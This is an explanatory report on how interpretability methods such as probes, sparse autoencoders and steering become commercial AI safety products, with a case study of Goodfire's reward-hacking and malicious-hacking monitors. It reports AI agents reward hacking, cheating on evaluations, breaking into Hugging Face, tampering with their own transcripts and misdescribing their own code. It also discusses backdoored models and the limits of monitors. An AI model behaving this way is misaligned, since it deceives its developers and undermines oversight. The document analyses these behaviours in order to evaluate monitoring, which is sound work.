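# How unverified interpretability claims spread into commercial safety products

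## What is an interpretability claim, and what counts as checking it?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It is needed because engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The result is billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Testing the outputs reveals a lot about a model, but not everything, because two models can give identical answers on a test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

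Companies now sell tools based on interpretability research, including lie detectors, tools that change a model's behaviour, and monitors that flag unwanted behaviour while a model is in use, such as Goodfire's monitors for AI agents. The finding behind a tool is often recent and available only as a preprint or a company blog post. Whether a buyer should trust the tool depends on what the researchers claimed, what the vendor claims, and who has checked either claim. Judging that requires some knowledge of the methods, which are simpler than their names suggest.

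### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise one after another. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and holds 3,584 activations per token at each layer. A single activation may not mean anything by itself.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image classifiers. The simplest way to build a probe is to average the activations on examples that have the property, subtract the average on examples that lack it, and score new inputs by projecting their activations onto the difference. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this with true and false sentences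 in *The Geometry of Truth*.

Suppose a model has two activations instead of 3,584, and we want a probe that detects dangerous requests. Two dangerous requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). The probe is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). To score a new input, we multiply its numbers by the probe's numbers and add the products. An input at (5, 1) scores 3×5 + 1×1 = 16, and an input at (1, 3) scores 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. The point halfway between the two averages scores 12, so 12 is a natural threshold, and the probe would flag the first input but not the second.

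A real probe computes the same sum with thousands of terms. Marks and Tegmark also give a version that adjusts the direction for how widely the activations spread within each group, and other researchers fit the direction by logistic regression. All of these methods produce one score per input, which matters more here than their differences.

The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. If three dangerous requests score 16, 14 and 8, and three harmless ones score 10, 6 and 5, there are nine pairs, and the dangerous request scores higher in eight of them. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the catch rate and the false-positive rate do. With the threshold at 12, the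 same probe flags two of the three dangerous requests, a catch rate of 67%, and none of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of zero. Papers tend to report the AUROC, although customers experience the other two rates.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe can find only concepts for which someone already has labelled examples. Researchers also wanted a list of everything a model represents. Inspecting single neurons doesn't produce one, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction or pattern in the activations that is said to stand for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features with two numbers. When many features were active at once, the network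 kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. This caused some interference, because one active feature then looked like faint activity in the features that overlapped with it. If large models do this too, reading neurons one by one won't reveal their features, and researchers need a way to separate the overlapping directions.

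A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active items from a large learned list. It first encodes an activation vector into a list of candidate items, often several times longer than the original vector. A penalty during training, or a hard cap, keeps most of the items at zero, and the network is trained to rebuild the original vector accurately from the few that remain. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate an item most strongly and writes a label such as "refusal" or "medical emergency". The label is a guess about the pattern in those texts, and it can be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate. Barez and colleagues also stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can mix meanings without it and SAEs can produce readable features where there is no superposition.

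Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. In the two-number model, adding the probe direction (3, 1) to the harmless input at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 4), which scores 16, so later layers receive activations resembling those of a dangerous request. If the model starts refusing, the direction influences refusal. Steering is therefore both a possible product and a test of cause and effect. But Barez and colleagues report that steering directions taken from one dataset often work worse on related tasks.

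### Present, used, useful

Interpretability results often reach the public as sentences like "the model knows when it is lying". A sentence like that can mean three different things:

- The information is present in the activations, so that a probe can recover it.
- The model uses the information, so that changing it changes the output.
- A tool built on it works for a customer, on the customer's own traffic and with a tolerable number of false alarms.

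Claims about presence and use are research claims, which describe what a method found in the models and data studied. The statement about the customer is a product claim. A model can contain information without using it. Suppose the next layer of the two-number model multiplies the second number by zero. A probe can still perfectly read whatever that number encodes, but the number has no effect on what the model writes.

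A medical experiment shows both gaps. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. If we take that number at face value, the information is present in the model, but its written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They raised the top 20 to their typical level in hazardous cases the model had caught, then to twice that level, and no answers changed. This suggests either that the features were associated with hazards but didn't drive the answers, or that the SAE, which the team had to train from scratch on these same 400 cases, was poor.

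Another intervention did have an effect. The team took the average activations on the hazards that the model caught, subtracted the average on those it missed, and steered along the difference. At high strength this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At half that strength it did clearly better than a random direction, so the direction seems to influence the model's answers. But a hospital that bought it as a fix for missed emergencies would find 60 of the 79 still missed, and the product claim would be false.

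There is reason to doubt the size of the first gap. The study reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior by subtracting 45% from 98%, but the 98% is an AUROC and the 45% is a catch rate, which are different kinds of measures. The 45% also depends on a keyword search through the model's answers, and Basu and colleagues disclose that a better search raises it to 73%. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title.

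*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures more cleanly the gap between information being present in a model and the model using it. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and broke down a probe for truth in the model into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Even the shared features would be a poor basis for an honesty product. In one run of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, with no gain in accuracy.

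A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain activations in image models that count objects changed the models' counts, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information, and the same applies when a vendor's probes find no sign of deception.

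Some products, such as monitors, don't need the use claim because they only have to detect problems. Barez and colleagues describe a probe on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The probe was built from pairs as crude as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no, and it picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Nobody had to show that the model used the direction the probe read. An editing or steering tool does need the use claim, because it works only if the model responds to the change.

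### The steps of checking

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In practice, this means putting a claim through a series of checks, each of which takes more work than the last.

The easiest check is to rerun the code, which catches bugs, misreported numbers and lucky random draws. Careful authors do part of this themselves. For example, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports each probe over 100 runs, each with a different random sample of sentences. But rerunning the same code on the same data will reproduce a mistaken conclusion just as well as a sound one.

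So the next check is to replicate the result on new models and new data. In their work on truth probes, for example, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of plain sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability a language model assigned to the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, since a model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe fitted only to the plain sentences could therefore detect likely text rather than truth, score well on those sentences, and fail on negated ones. Earlier truth probes had failed on negation, so Marks and Tegmark tested theirs on other topics and sentence forms. SAE features have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers found on chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

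Then there are baselines. A baseline is a simpler method, or a random one, that a new method must beat, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's standing problems, next to cherry-picked examples. For a probe, one good baseline is a second probe trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the probe is showing off its own capacity to fit data. For steering, the baselines are a random direction and a plain written instruction. The instruction is no straw man: Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point to a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. (Random baselines have since undone some well-known SAE results.)

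The medical study shows why interpretability results need a baseline. It also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts. Switching off the concepts linked to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but switching off random concepts corrected 26. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 needs a baseline as well. Of the 144 hazardous cases, 132 were vignettes written for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell vignettes from messages, with no medical knowledge, would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 on that mix. The probe scores well above this, but its result should be compared with 0.83 rather than with the 0.5 expected by chance.

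None of this tests a product. A product has a threshold, runs on a particular version of a model, and receives inputs that its makers did not pick. It needs an independent test, meaning an evaluation by someone with no stake in the result, on data the vendor did not choose. The base rate (how common the bad cases are in real use) can by itself determine the result. On the study's 200 written vignettes, 132 of them hazardous, a monitor that catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases would raise about 119 true alarms and 7 false ones. On the 200 real messages, 12 of them hazardous, the same monitor would raise about 11 true alarms and 19 false ones, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

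A single test also becomes outdated when a developer retrains the model, because the activations shift and a probe fitted to the old version can degrade. Barez and colleagues warn that such failures are silent, since a steering direction that stops working raises no error.

### What "unverified" means

A claim is unverified when it lacks the check that kind of claim needs. "Hazard information is present in this model" needs fresh data and a fair baseline. "The model uses it" needs an intervention that has a larger effect than a random one. "Our monitor will catch misbehaving agents in your company" needs an independent test of the monitor, which replicating the underlying research cannot replace. Many unverified claims will turn out to be true, and a vendor may have run excellent tests in private, but the buyer has no way to tell. Much of this falls into a category Orgad and colleagues call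 "high concreteness, low validation", meaning precise proposals for action that nobody has yet shown to work.

Where a paper is published is a limited guide to how well its claims have been checked. A preprint is a paper posted online before, or without, peer review. Moderators of preprint servers screen for topic and form but do not check results. A company research post gets whatever review the company chooses. Barez and colleagues colour-code their citations to distinguish both from formally published work, but they add that some of these documents may have had substantial internal review and that the colour does not indicate low quality. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published on its own research site, acknowledges that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

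Peer review means that a few specialists have read the paper and found it sound enough to publish, but they seldom rerun the experiments. Orgad and colleagues note that an interpretability paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, without showing that the method is useful outside research. Product claims don't go through any of these channels.

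## Which safety products are sold on interpretability, and what do they promise?

By late 2026 at least six companies were selling, or preparing to sell, safety tools that read or edit a model's activations. The companies promise to detect bad behaviour, remove it, explain outputs for compliance, or supply a model that people can interpret from the start. Almost all the published evidence for these tools comes from the companies that make them.

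### The vendors

Goodfire is by far the best funded. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024, and Goodfire soon raised a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Within a year came a second round, with Anthropic among the investors, described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. (OpenAI has since explored buying it for more than $5 billion, The Information reported.)

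Goodfire's first product, Ember, launched in December 2024. Developers could send text to one of two Meta Llama models on Goodfire's servers and read or adjust the model's SAE features. At launch, Goodfire named the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI-testing firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as early users. Its 2026 product, Silico, is broader and includes an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own model. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire pitches Silico to anyone who trains models, including biology labs. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam. Goodfire also launched monitors for AI agents in October 2026.

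Guide Labs thinks researchers should build readable models instead of trying to decode finished ones. It released a language model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, and in June it opened Clarity, a chatbot running on that model, to invited users. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) present one visible difference from other chatbots, a button for amplifying or suppressing concepts in the answer.

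Resect AI, based in Washington State, launched publicly in September 2026 with $25 million from private equity investors it did not name. Its planned NeuroWave suite is meant to catch hallucinations (confident false statements) inside the model. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) noted that the company's page for open-source tools was still empty.

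CTGT edits features while a model runs. On its launch page at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, it also promises to train models "10x faster with 10x less compute".

Realm Labs and Starseer also sell to security teams. According to NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox* (2026), Saurabh Shintre founded Realm Labs in 2023 after leading AI security research at Symantec and Splunk, and the company received $5 million from Crosspoint Capital Partners at the 2026 RSAC security conference. Conference Intel's *Glass-Box Security* (2026) summarises a method for defending AI agents that Starseer's Carl Hurd presented at another security conference. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, also lists Tilde, which released a tool for SAE-based control in 2024 and then moved to infrastructure, and Wisent, which sells guardrails that filter activations.

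| Vendor and product | Promise | Method named | Published evidence | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Ember | "drastically increase the model's robustness to jailbreaks" | SAE features and steering | A test on jailbreak prompts; a classifier of financial sentiment | Goodfire; no outside test found |
| Goodfire, Silico | "diagnose failures before they occur in production" | Probes, SAEs, causal analysis, tracing of training data | Research results for the methods, none found for the product | Goodfire; no outside test found |
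| Guide Labs, Clarity | "align your LLM product without resorting to training", in the words of Plant and Guo | A model with built-in concepts | Demonstrations; a test of harmful prompts on the underlying model | Guide Labs; Basu and colleagues tested the underlying model |
| Resect AI, NeuroWave | "observes exactly when and how models fail, and surgically fixes them", an executive told SiliconANGLE | Reading and changing the model's internals as it writes | None found for NeuroWave; scores for two separate fact-checking models | Resect's own model cards; no outside test found |
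| CTGT | "Automatically detect and eliminate hallucinations", on its page at Y Combinator | Editing features as the model runs | A test on 100 sensitive questions | CTGT; no outside test found |
| Realm Labs | AI applications that are "more trustworthy, reliable, and secure", a mission quoted by NSFOCUS | Interpretability used for security monitoring | None found | No outside test found |
| Starseer | Measuring dangerous concepts "before they become dangerous actions", as Conference Intel put it | Direction and strength of activations | A conference talk | No outside test found |

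Goodfire does have one independent audit. In its announcement of a SOC 2 Type II certification, the company reports that the auditors found no exceptions, but this kind of audit examines how a company protects its customers' data, not whether a probe works.

### Detection

Resect calls NeuroWave a polygraph for neural networks. Starseer's method is easier to examine because Hurd named the two quantities it measures. Cosine similarity is how closely an activation vector lines up with a "dangerous" direction, and scalar projection is how far the vector extends along that direction.

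With the probe (3, 1) from the previous section's two-number model, an input at (5, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a projection of 5.1. An input at (0.5, 0.1) points in the same direction but is a tenth as long, so it has the same cosine similarity and a projection of only 0.5. A monitor that used direction alone would treat the two alike.

Vendors give three reasons for monitoring a model's activations instead of having a second language model judge its outputs, and the first is cost. Mark Bissell of Goodfire complained in a 2025 talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that a judge adds computing costs and is one more model to monitor and upgrade. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe at one layer needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while a judge of the same size needs about seven billion. Real savings are much smaller because extracting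 the activations and running the surrounding software add to the cost. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* claims a cost about 90 times lower than a judge's, but that figure comes from using probes in training, and the savings in live monitoring may differ.

Vendors also argue that probes can act sooner than judges. A judge usually reads a finished answer, while a probe gives a score at every token, so software can interrupt an answer after ten words. Resect relies heavily on this argument. According to GeekWire, the company claims to work "in-stream" and change the model's behaviour before a hallucination can occur. A judge can read unfinished answers too, but each extra reading costs money.

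The most interesting argument is that a model may represent something it never states in its output. Hurd's case for Starseer rests on this, and Shintre made a similar case for Realm Labs in the SecuritySenses episode *Securing AI from within with Saurabh Shintre*, which covered why monitoring inputs and outputs is no longer enough. The argument is sound in principle, because a judge that sees only a polite email can't detect that the model represented the recipient as a fraud victim. But researchers can easily overstate such a gap, as the medical study by Basu and colleagues showed.

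The cost argument also leaves out some drawbacks of probes. A probe needs access to activations, which a company renting a closed model over the internet normally doesn't get. The company receives only text, which is all a judge needs. The need for activations is presumably why the products run on open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, or on the vendor's own. Bissell's complaint about upkeep applies to probes as well, since a customer who switches to a new model has to replace the probe but can keep the judge.

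A buyer of a detector therefore needs its catch rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, measured on traffic like the buyer's own, and the same figures for a judge. The published numbers measure other things. Resect's figures are for its Veritas models, which check facts in text. The smaller model averaged 72.3% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which doesn't measure how well a tool that reads activations works. Goodfire built a financial sentiment classifier from three SAE features and reported 75% accuracy. That figure also needs a baseline, because if 70% of the items were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score 70%.

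### Removing unwanted behaviour

Goodfire proposes using Ember to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When Ember detects a jailbreak pattern in the model's features, it turns up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tested this on prompts from a public set called StrongREJECT and said that it would not affect performance, latency or cost. But tests on jailbreak prompts alone can't show that performance is unaffected, because they don't measure how often the detector fires on harmless requests. If it fires on 1% of them, a service that handles a million harmless requests will wrongly refuse 10,000.

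Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) has the same gap. The company took harmful prompts from another public dataset, WildGuard, and either suppressed the concepts behind the harmful answers or copied in the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". Harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. But a model that refused every request would score 0% on this test, and copying in a refusal pushes the model toward refusing more, so a buyer would also need to know how often it refuses ordinary questions.

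Guide Labs says its method did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. But the fine-tuned model was a Llama, so the result could partly reflect the difference between the models. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B would separate the effect of the method from that of the model, and suppressing random concepts would show whether the choice of concepts mattered. The company admits it has "only begun to stress-test" the method's reliability.

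CTGT's experiment instead made a model refuse less. The company told VentureBeat that a version of DeepSeek's R1 answered 32 of 100 sensitive questions before the edit and 96 after it. This suggests that the edit changes refusals, but it is little evidence for the promise to eliminate hallucinations, because a model that answers more questions may well give more false answers.

Goodfire gives more evidence for its claim about hallucinations. The company trained Google's Gemma 3 12B using probes to supply the reward, and reports 58% fewer hallucinations with no loss on performance benchmarks. The funding announcement rounds this to "by half". The usual worry with such training is that the model learns to score well on the probes without becoming more truthful. A convincing test would count false statements using a method that wasn't part of the training, on subjects the training didn't cover.

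Goodfire seems to be moving from correcting models as they run to shaping how they are trained. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he was fairly optimistic about monitoring, but that developers will ultimately have to control what models learn. Customers who buy help with training get a changed model, which they can test like any other without having to trust the interpretability work behind it.

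### Explanations for compliance

Resect says its tool will produce an audit trail for compliance and due diligence, and names finance and healthcare among its target industries. Clarity already lets users click on part of an answer to see which concepts contributed to it and which passages in the training data resemble it.

An explanation of this kind can look right and still be wrong about the cause. Guide Labs says its method traces an output to "the specific training documents that shaped it", but the method finds the passages closest in meaning. In one of the company's own examples, the model wrote that Barack Obama was the 44th US president, and the passage displayed as a source is about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th. The passage is on a similar topic, but the model can't have learned about Obama from it.

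To show that a document shaped an answer, a developer has to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. This is expensive, but Goodfire has done something like it. Its researchers used probes to find training examples that seemed responsible for a harmful behaviour, then removed them and retrained the model, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. The result supports the claim that those examples, as a group, contributed to the behaviour. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same kind of evidence before accepting an audit trail.

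Plant and Guo's hiring example is much harder to accept. They asked Clarity to describe a computer scientist, and the description was male. After they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the new description was gender neutral. They conclude that "we can be more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process". One rewritten description is very weak evidence for that, because a model can avoid the word "he" and still rank women lower. An employer would want to see how the model rates thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender, before and after suppressing the concept.

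### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs calls decoding finished models "reading tea leaves" and cites, among other evidence, work in which random baselines matched trained SAEs. The company has an interest in making this criticism because SAEs are a core method of its largest competitor, and its own alternative deserves the same scrutiny.

Steerling-8B computes its predictions from about 33,000 human-labeled concepts, about 100,000 more that the model discovered during training, and a residual for what the concepts don't capture. Each of these adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible next word. If a marine-life concept adds 2.0 to the score for "fish", other concepts add 0.5 and the residual adds 0.3, the total is 2.8. Suppressing the marine-life concept lowers the total to exactly 0.8. An SAE can't be this exact because it only approximates the original activations.

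The exactness covers only the last step, though. The rest of the network determines how active each concept is, and that part is as opaque as in any other model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, but this figure includes discovered concepts, so the share from human-labelled concepts must be lower. The company also reports that the model detects its labelled concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962. This is evidence that the labels fit the text, but it doesn't show what happens when someone edits a concept.

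Customers also need to know how much capability they give up for interpretability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training. This is a respectable result for a small company, but the comparison models are also small, and a business choosing a chatbot in late 2026 will compare Clarity with far stronger ones.

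Steerling-8B is the only model in the table for which an outside test turned up, and the result was poor. Guide Labs argues that if predictions really flow through the concepts, editing the concepts will change what the model does. Basu and colleagues found that edits did change the model's behavior, but editing random concepts worked better than editing relevant ones. The design guarantees that an edit affects the word scores, but a customer who picks a concept by its label also needs the effect to match the label. The test covered only one medical task and came out in March, when Guide Labs had released only a base model. Clarity uses a later version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and no outside test of that version was found.

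## How does a research finding become a product? The case of Goodfire's agent monitors

On 17 September 2026, Goodfire published a paper and a research post about AI agents that cheat. On 8 October, it launched monitors for AI agents through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Goodfire gave a catch rate, a false-positive rate, the name of the model it tested and a price, which is more than most vendors disclose. A buyer can use these figures to estimate how the monitor would perform in practice. The estimate is less impressive than the headline catch rate of 93%, but better than a buyer might first expect from the number of false alarms.

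### From plan to launch

Goodfire planned the product before it published the finding. *Our Series B*, its funding announcement of 5 February 2026, lists "inference-time monitors" among the uses of the company's platform (inference means running a trained model). Later that month, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company collected activations from a trillion-parameter model. Much interpretability research uses small models, but a monitor has to work on the large ones that customers run.

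An incident in July then strengthened the case for monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The Information reports that OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times as OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

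Goodfire still needed access to the activations of its customers' models, which a company that hosts open models can provide. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, the model in the launch figures, under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own machines (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Baseten, a large host, raised $1.5 billion in June at a valuation of $13 billion, and its key customers include Cursor and Notion (Belkhit, 2026, *Baseten Builds a Distribution Channel for Specialized Model Labs*). A monitor built into such a service could reach many businesses that have no interpretability staff.

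It is fine to plan a product before doing the research, but outside researchers had only 21 days between the paper's publication and the launch. That is very little time to repeat experiments on models of this size, so the early customers were relying on Goodfire's own tests.

### What Goodfire found

Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent is reward hacking when it collects the reward without doing what the developer wanted. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting function might find the test file and return the answers listed there.

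Goodfire looked for reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. The company reports finding it in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

The definition of reward hacking behind these rates seems broad. By Goodfire's account, a model might notice that it is being evaluated, think about tests it can't see, or reproduce a remembered solution when told to work the problem out. Only the last is necessarily cheating. An agent might reason that the hidden tests will probably include an empty list, and write a better program because it handles that case. If such reasoning was enough to count a run as reward hacking, the rate of actual cheating is lower than 50 to 96%, perhaps much lower.

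Other tests have given very different rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported results from a benchmark of environments that tempt a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, adding a sentence that told Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The runs were also hard to label correctly. At first, peralice took some of the flagged runs for grading errors, but then found that the model had misdescribed its own code.

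Goodfire also wrote that reward hacking "may be worsening" as models become more capable. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both claims could be true, since Goodfire tested open models and the report is about closed ones. But the cheating rate for one set of models and benchmarks is a poor guide to how often a customer's own agents cheat.

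To find a signal of reward hacking inside the models, Goodfire took the difference between their average activations on honest and dishonest code, using simple synthetic examples. This is the simplest of the methods in the first section. An honest example might add up a list of numbers, while its dishonest counterpart just returns 15 because the test expects 15. The difference between their activations may reflect the idea of gaming a test. It may also reflect a surface feature, such as a bare number where the honest version has a loop, and a probe built on that would detect bare numbers instead of reward hacking.

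Goodfire raises this worry itself and addresses it by looking at which passages of internet text activate the direction most strongly. One is about how manufacturers may design computers that are fast only during speed tests. Another is about a program that had to turn aerial photos into maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later. Neither passage resembles a synthetic code example, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a metric.

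However, both passages are about cheating, so the direction could represent the topic. In that case, an agent summarising an article on exam fraud would score high, and so would an honest agent that recognises a shortcut as cheating and decides against it. Settling this would require full sessions with reliable labels, including many in which cheating comes up but the agent doesn't cheat.

The title of the post states that models know when they are reward hacking, but Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks in the body. The quotation marks are closer to the evidence, which shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it or feels anything like guilt. A monitor can work as long as the information is present, so the distinction matters more for the title than for the product.

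*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also supports the idea. It describes a similar monitor, built by training SAEs and then fitting simple classifiers that score every token. The researchers tested several families of models that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. This doesn't replicate Goodfire's result, because the models and the method differ, but it makes the basic claim more believable.

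The most commercially important claim in the September post is that the probes catch reward hacking missed by monitors of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Goodfire says this is because models can control what they write. Some models in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Goodfire also cites a counterpoint by Von Arx and Deng, who argue that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it isn't faithful.

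A buyer evaluating this claim should ask whether both monitors had the same false-positive rate, because a detector that flags more sessions will nearly always catch something that a stricter one misses. The buyer should also ask how many cases the chain-of-thought monitor caught and the probes missed. If each catches cases the other misses, the buyer may want both.

The comparison should also include simple programs. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a very small model that learned arithmetic with a bug planted in the program that awarded the reward. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones. But it is relevant to one behaviour that Goodfire lists, copying a published solution word for word,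 which a program can detect by comparing the two texts.

### Two kinds of hacking

The launch figures are for malicious hacking, not reward hacking. Goodfire reported that on Kimi K3 its monitor caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Malicious hacking ordinarily means breaking into computer systems. It can overlap with reward hacking, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did both. But an agent can reward hack by copying a solution from memory, without breaking into anything. An agent that steals passwords because a criminal told it to is hacking maliciously, but it may not be reward hacking, since it may be doing its task exactly as instructed.

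The September research therefore makes the October product more plausible but can't replace a test of it. Goodfire could reasonably have taken a method that worked for one behaviour and applied it to another, and the 93% is some evidence that this succeeded. But a customer shouldn't combine the two sets of results, because they cover different behaviours. Goodfire's statement that its probes "generalize well beyond the data they were trained on" is about reward hacking. A software company can't use the 93% to estimate how often the monitor would catch an agent that fakes its test results.

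Malicious hacking also poses its own difficulty because the same actions can be criminal or authorized. TechInformed reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network. The evaluators gave the model initial access and let it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Those sessions contained all the steps of a serious break-in, but the network's owners had asked for it.

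Security teams do this kind of work every day. Their permission may exist only in a contract that the model never receives, so neither the activations nor the text can reveal it. The 5.5% false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless sessions were in the test. If most were ordinary coding, a security company should expect a much higher rate.

### What a million sessions would look like

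Even if both rates are exactly right, the share of flags that are correct still depends on the base rate. The base rates used here are assumptions, so a customer would have to substitute its own estimate.

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is malicious. In a million sessions, the monitor would catch 930 of the 1,000 malicious ones and wrongly flag 54,945 (5.5%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of its 55,875 flags, 930 (1.7%) would be correct.

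| Assumed share of malicious sessions | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 14.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94.4% |

The 50% in the last row is the low end of the range that Goodfire reported for reward hacking on benchmarks. In its September post, Goodfire stresses uses in training, such as pausing a run while a hack is in progress or finding the broken tasks that encourage hacking. With the same two error rates, nearly all flags would be right for a developer using the monitor this way, but nearly all would be wrong for a host watching its paying customers for rare crimes.

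The monitor can still be useful to the host. A security team that reviewed 55,875 sessions picked at random would expect to find about 56 malicious ones. If it reviewed the same number of sessions flagged by the monitor, it would expect to find 930. But few companies can have people read that many sessions. Goodfire argues that human review is infeasible at scale, and mentions that an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A 5.5% false-positive rate on that many harmless transcripts would produce about 26 million flags.

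Goodfire's design deals with this by having a second model review what the probe flags. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the malicious sessions it receives and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones. Then 837 malicious sessions and about 2,750 harmless ones remain, and 23% of the alarms are correct, up from 1.7%. If the second model dismisses 99% of the harmless sessions, the share rises to 60%. A person could plausibly work through either set of alarms, so the second review would make a high false-positive rate at the first stage much less of a problem.

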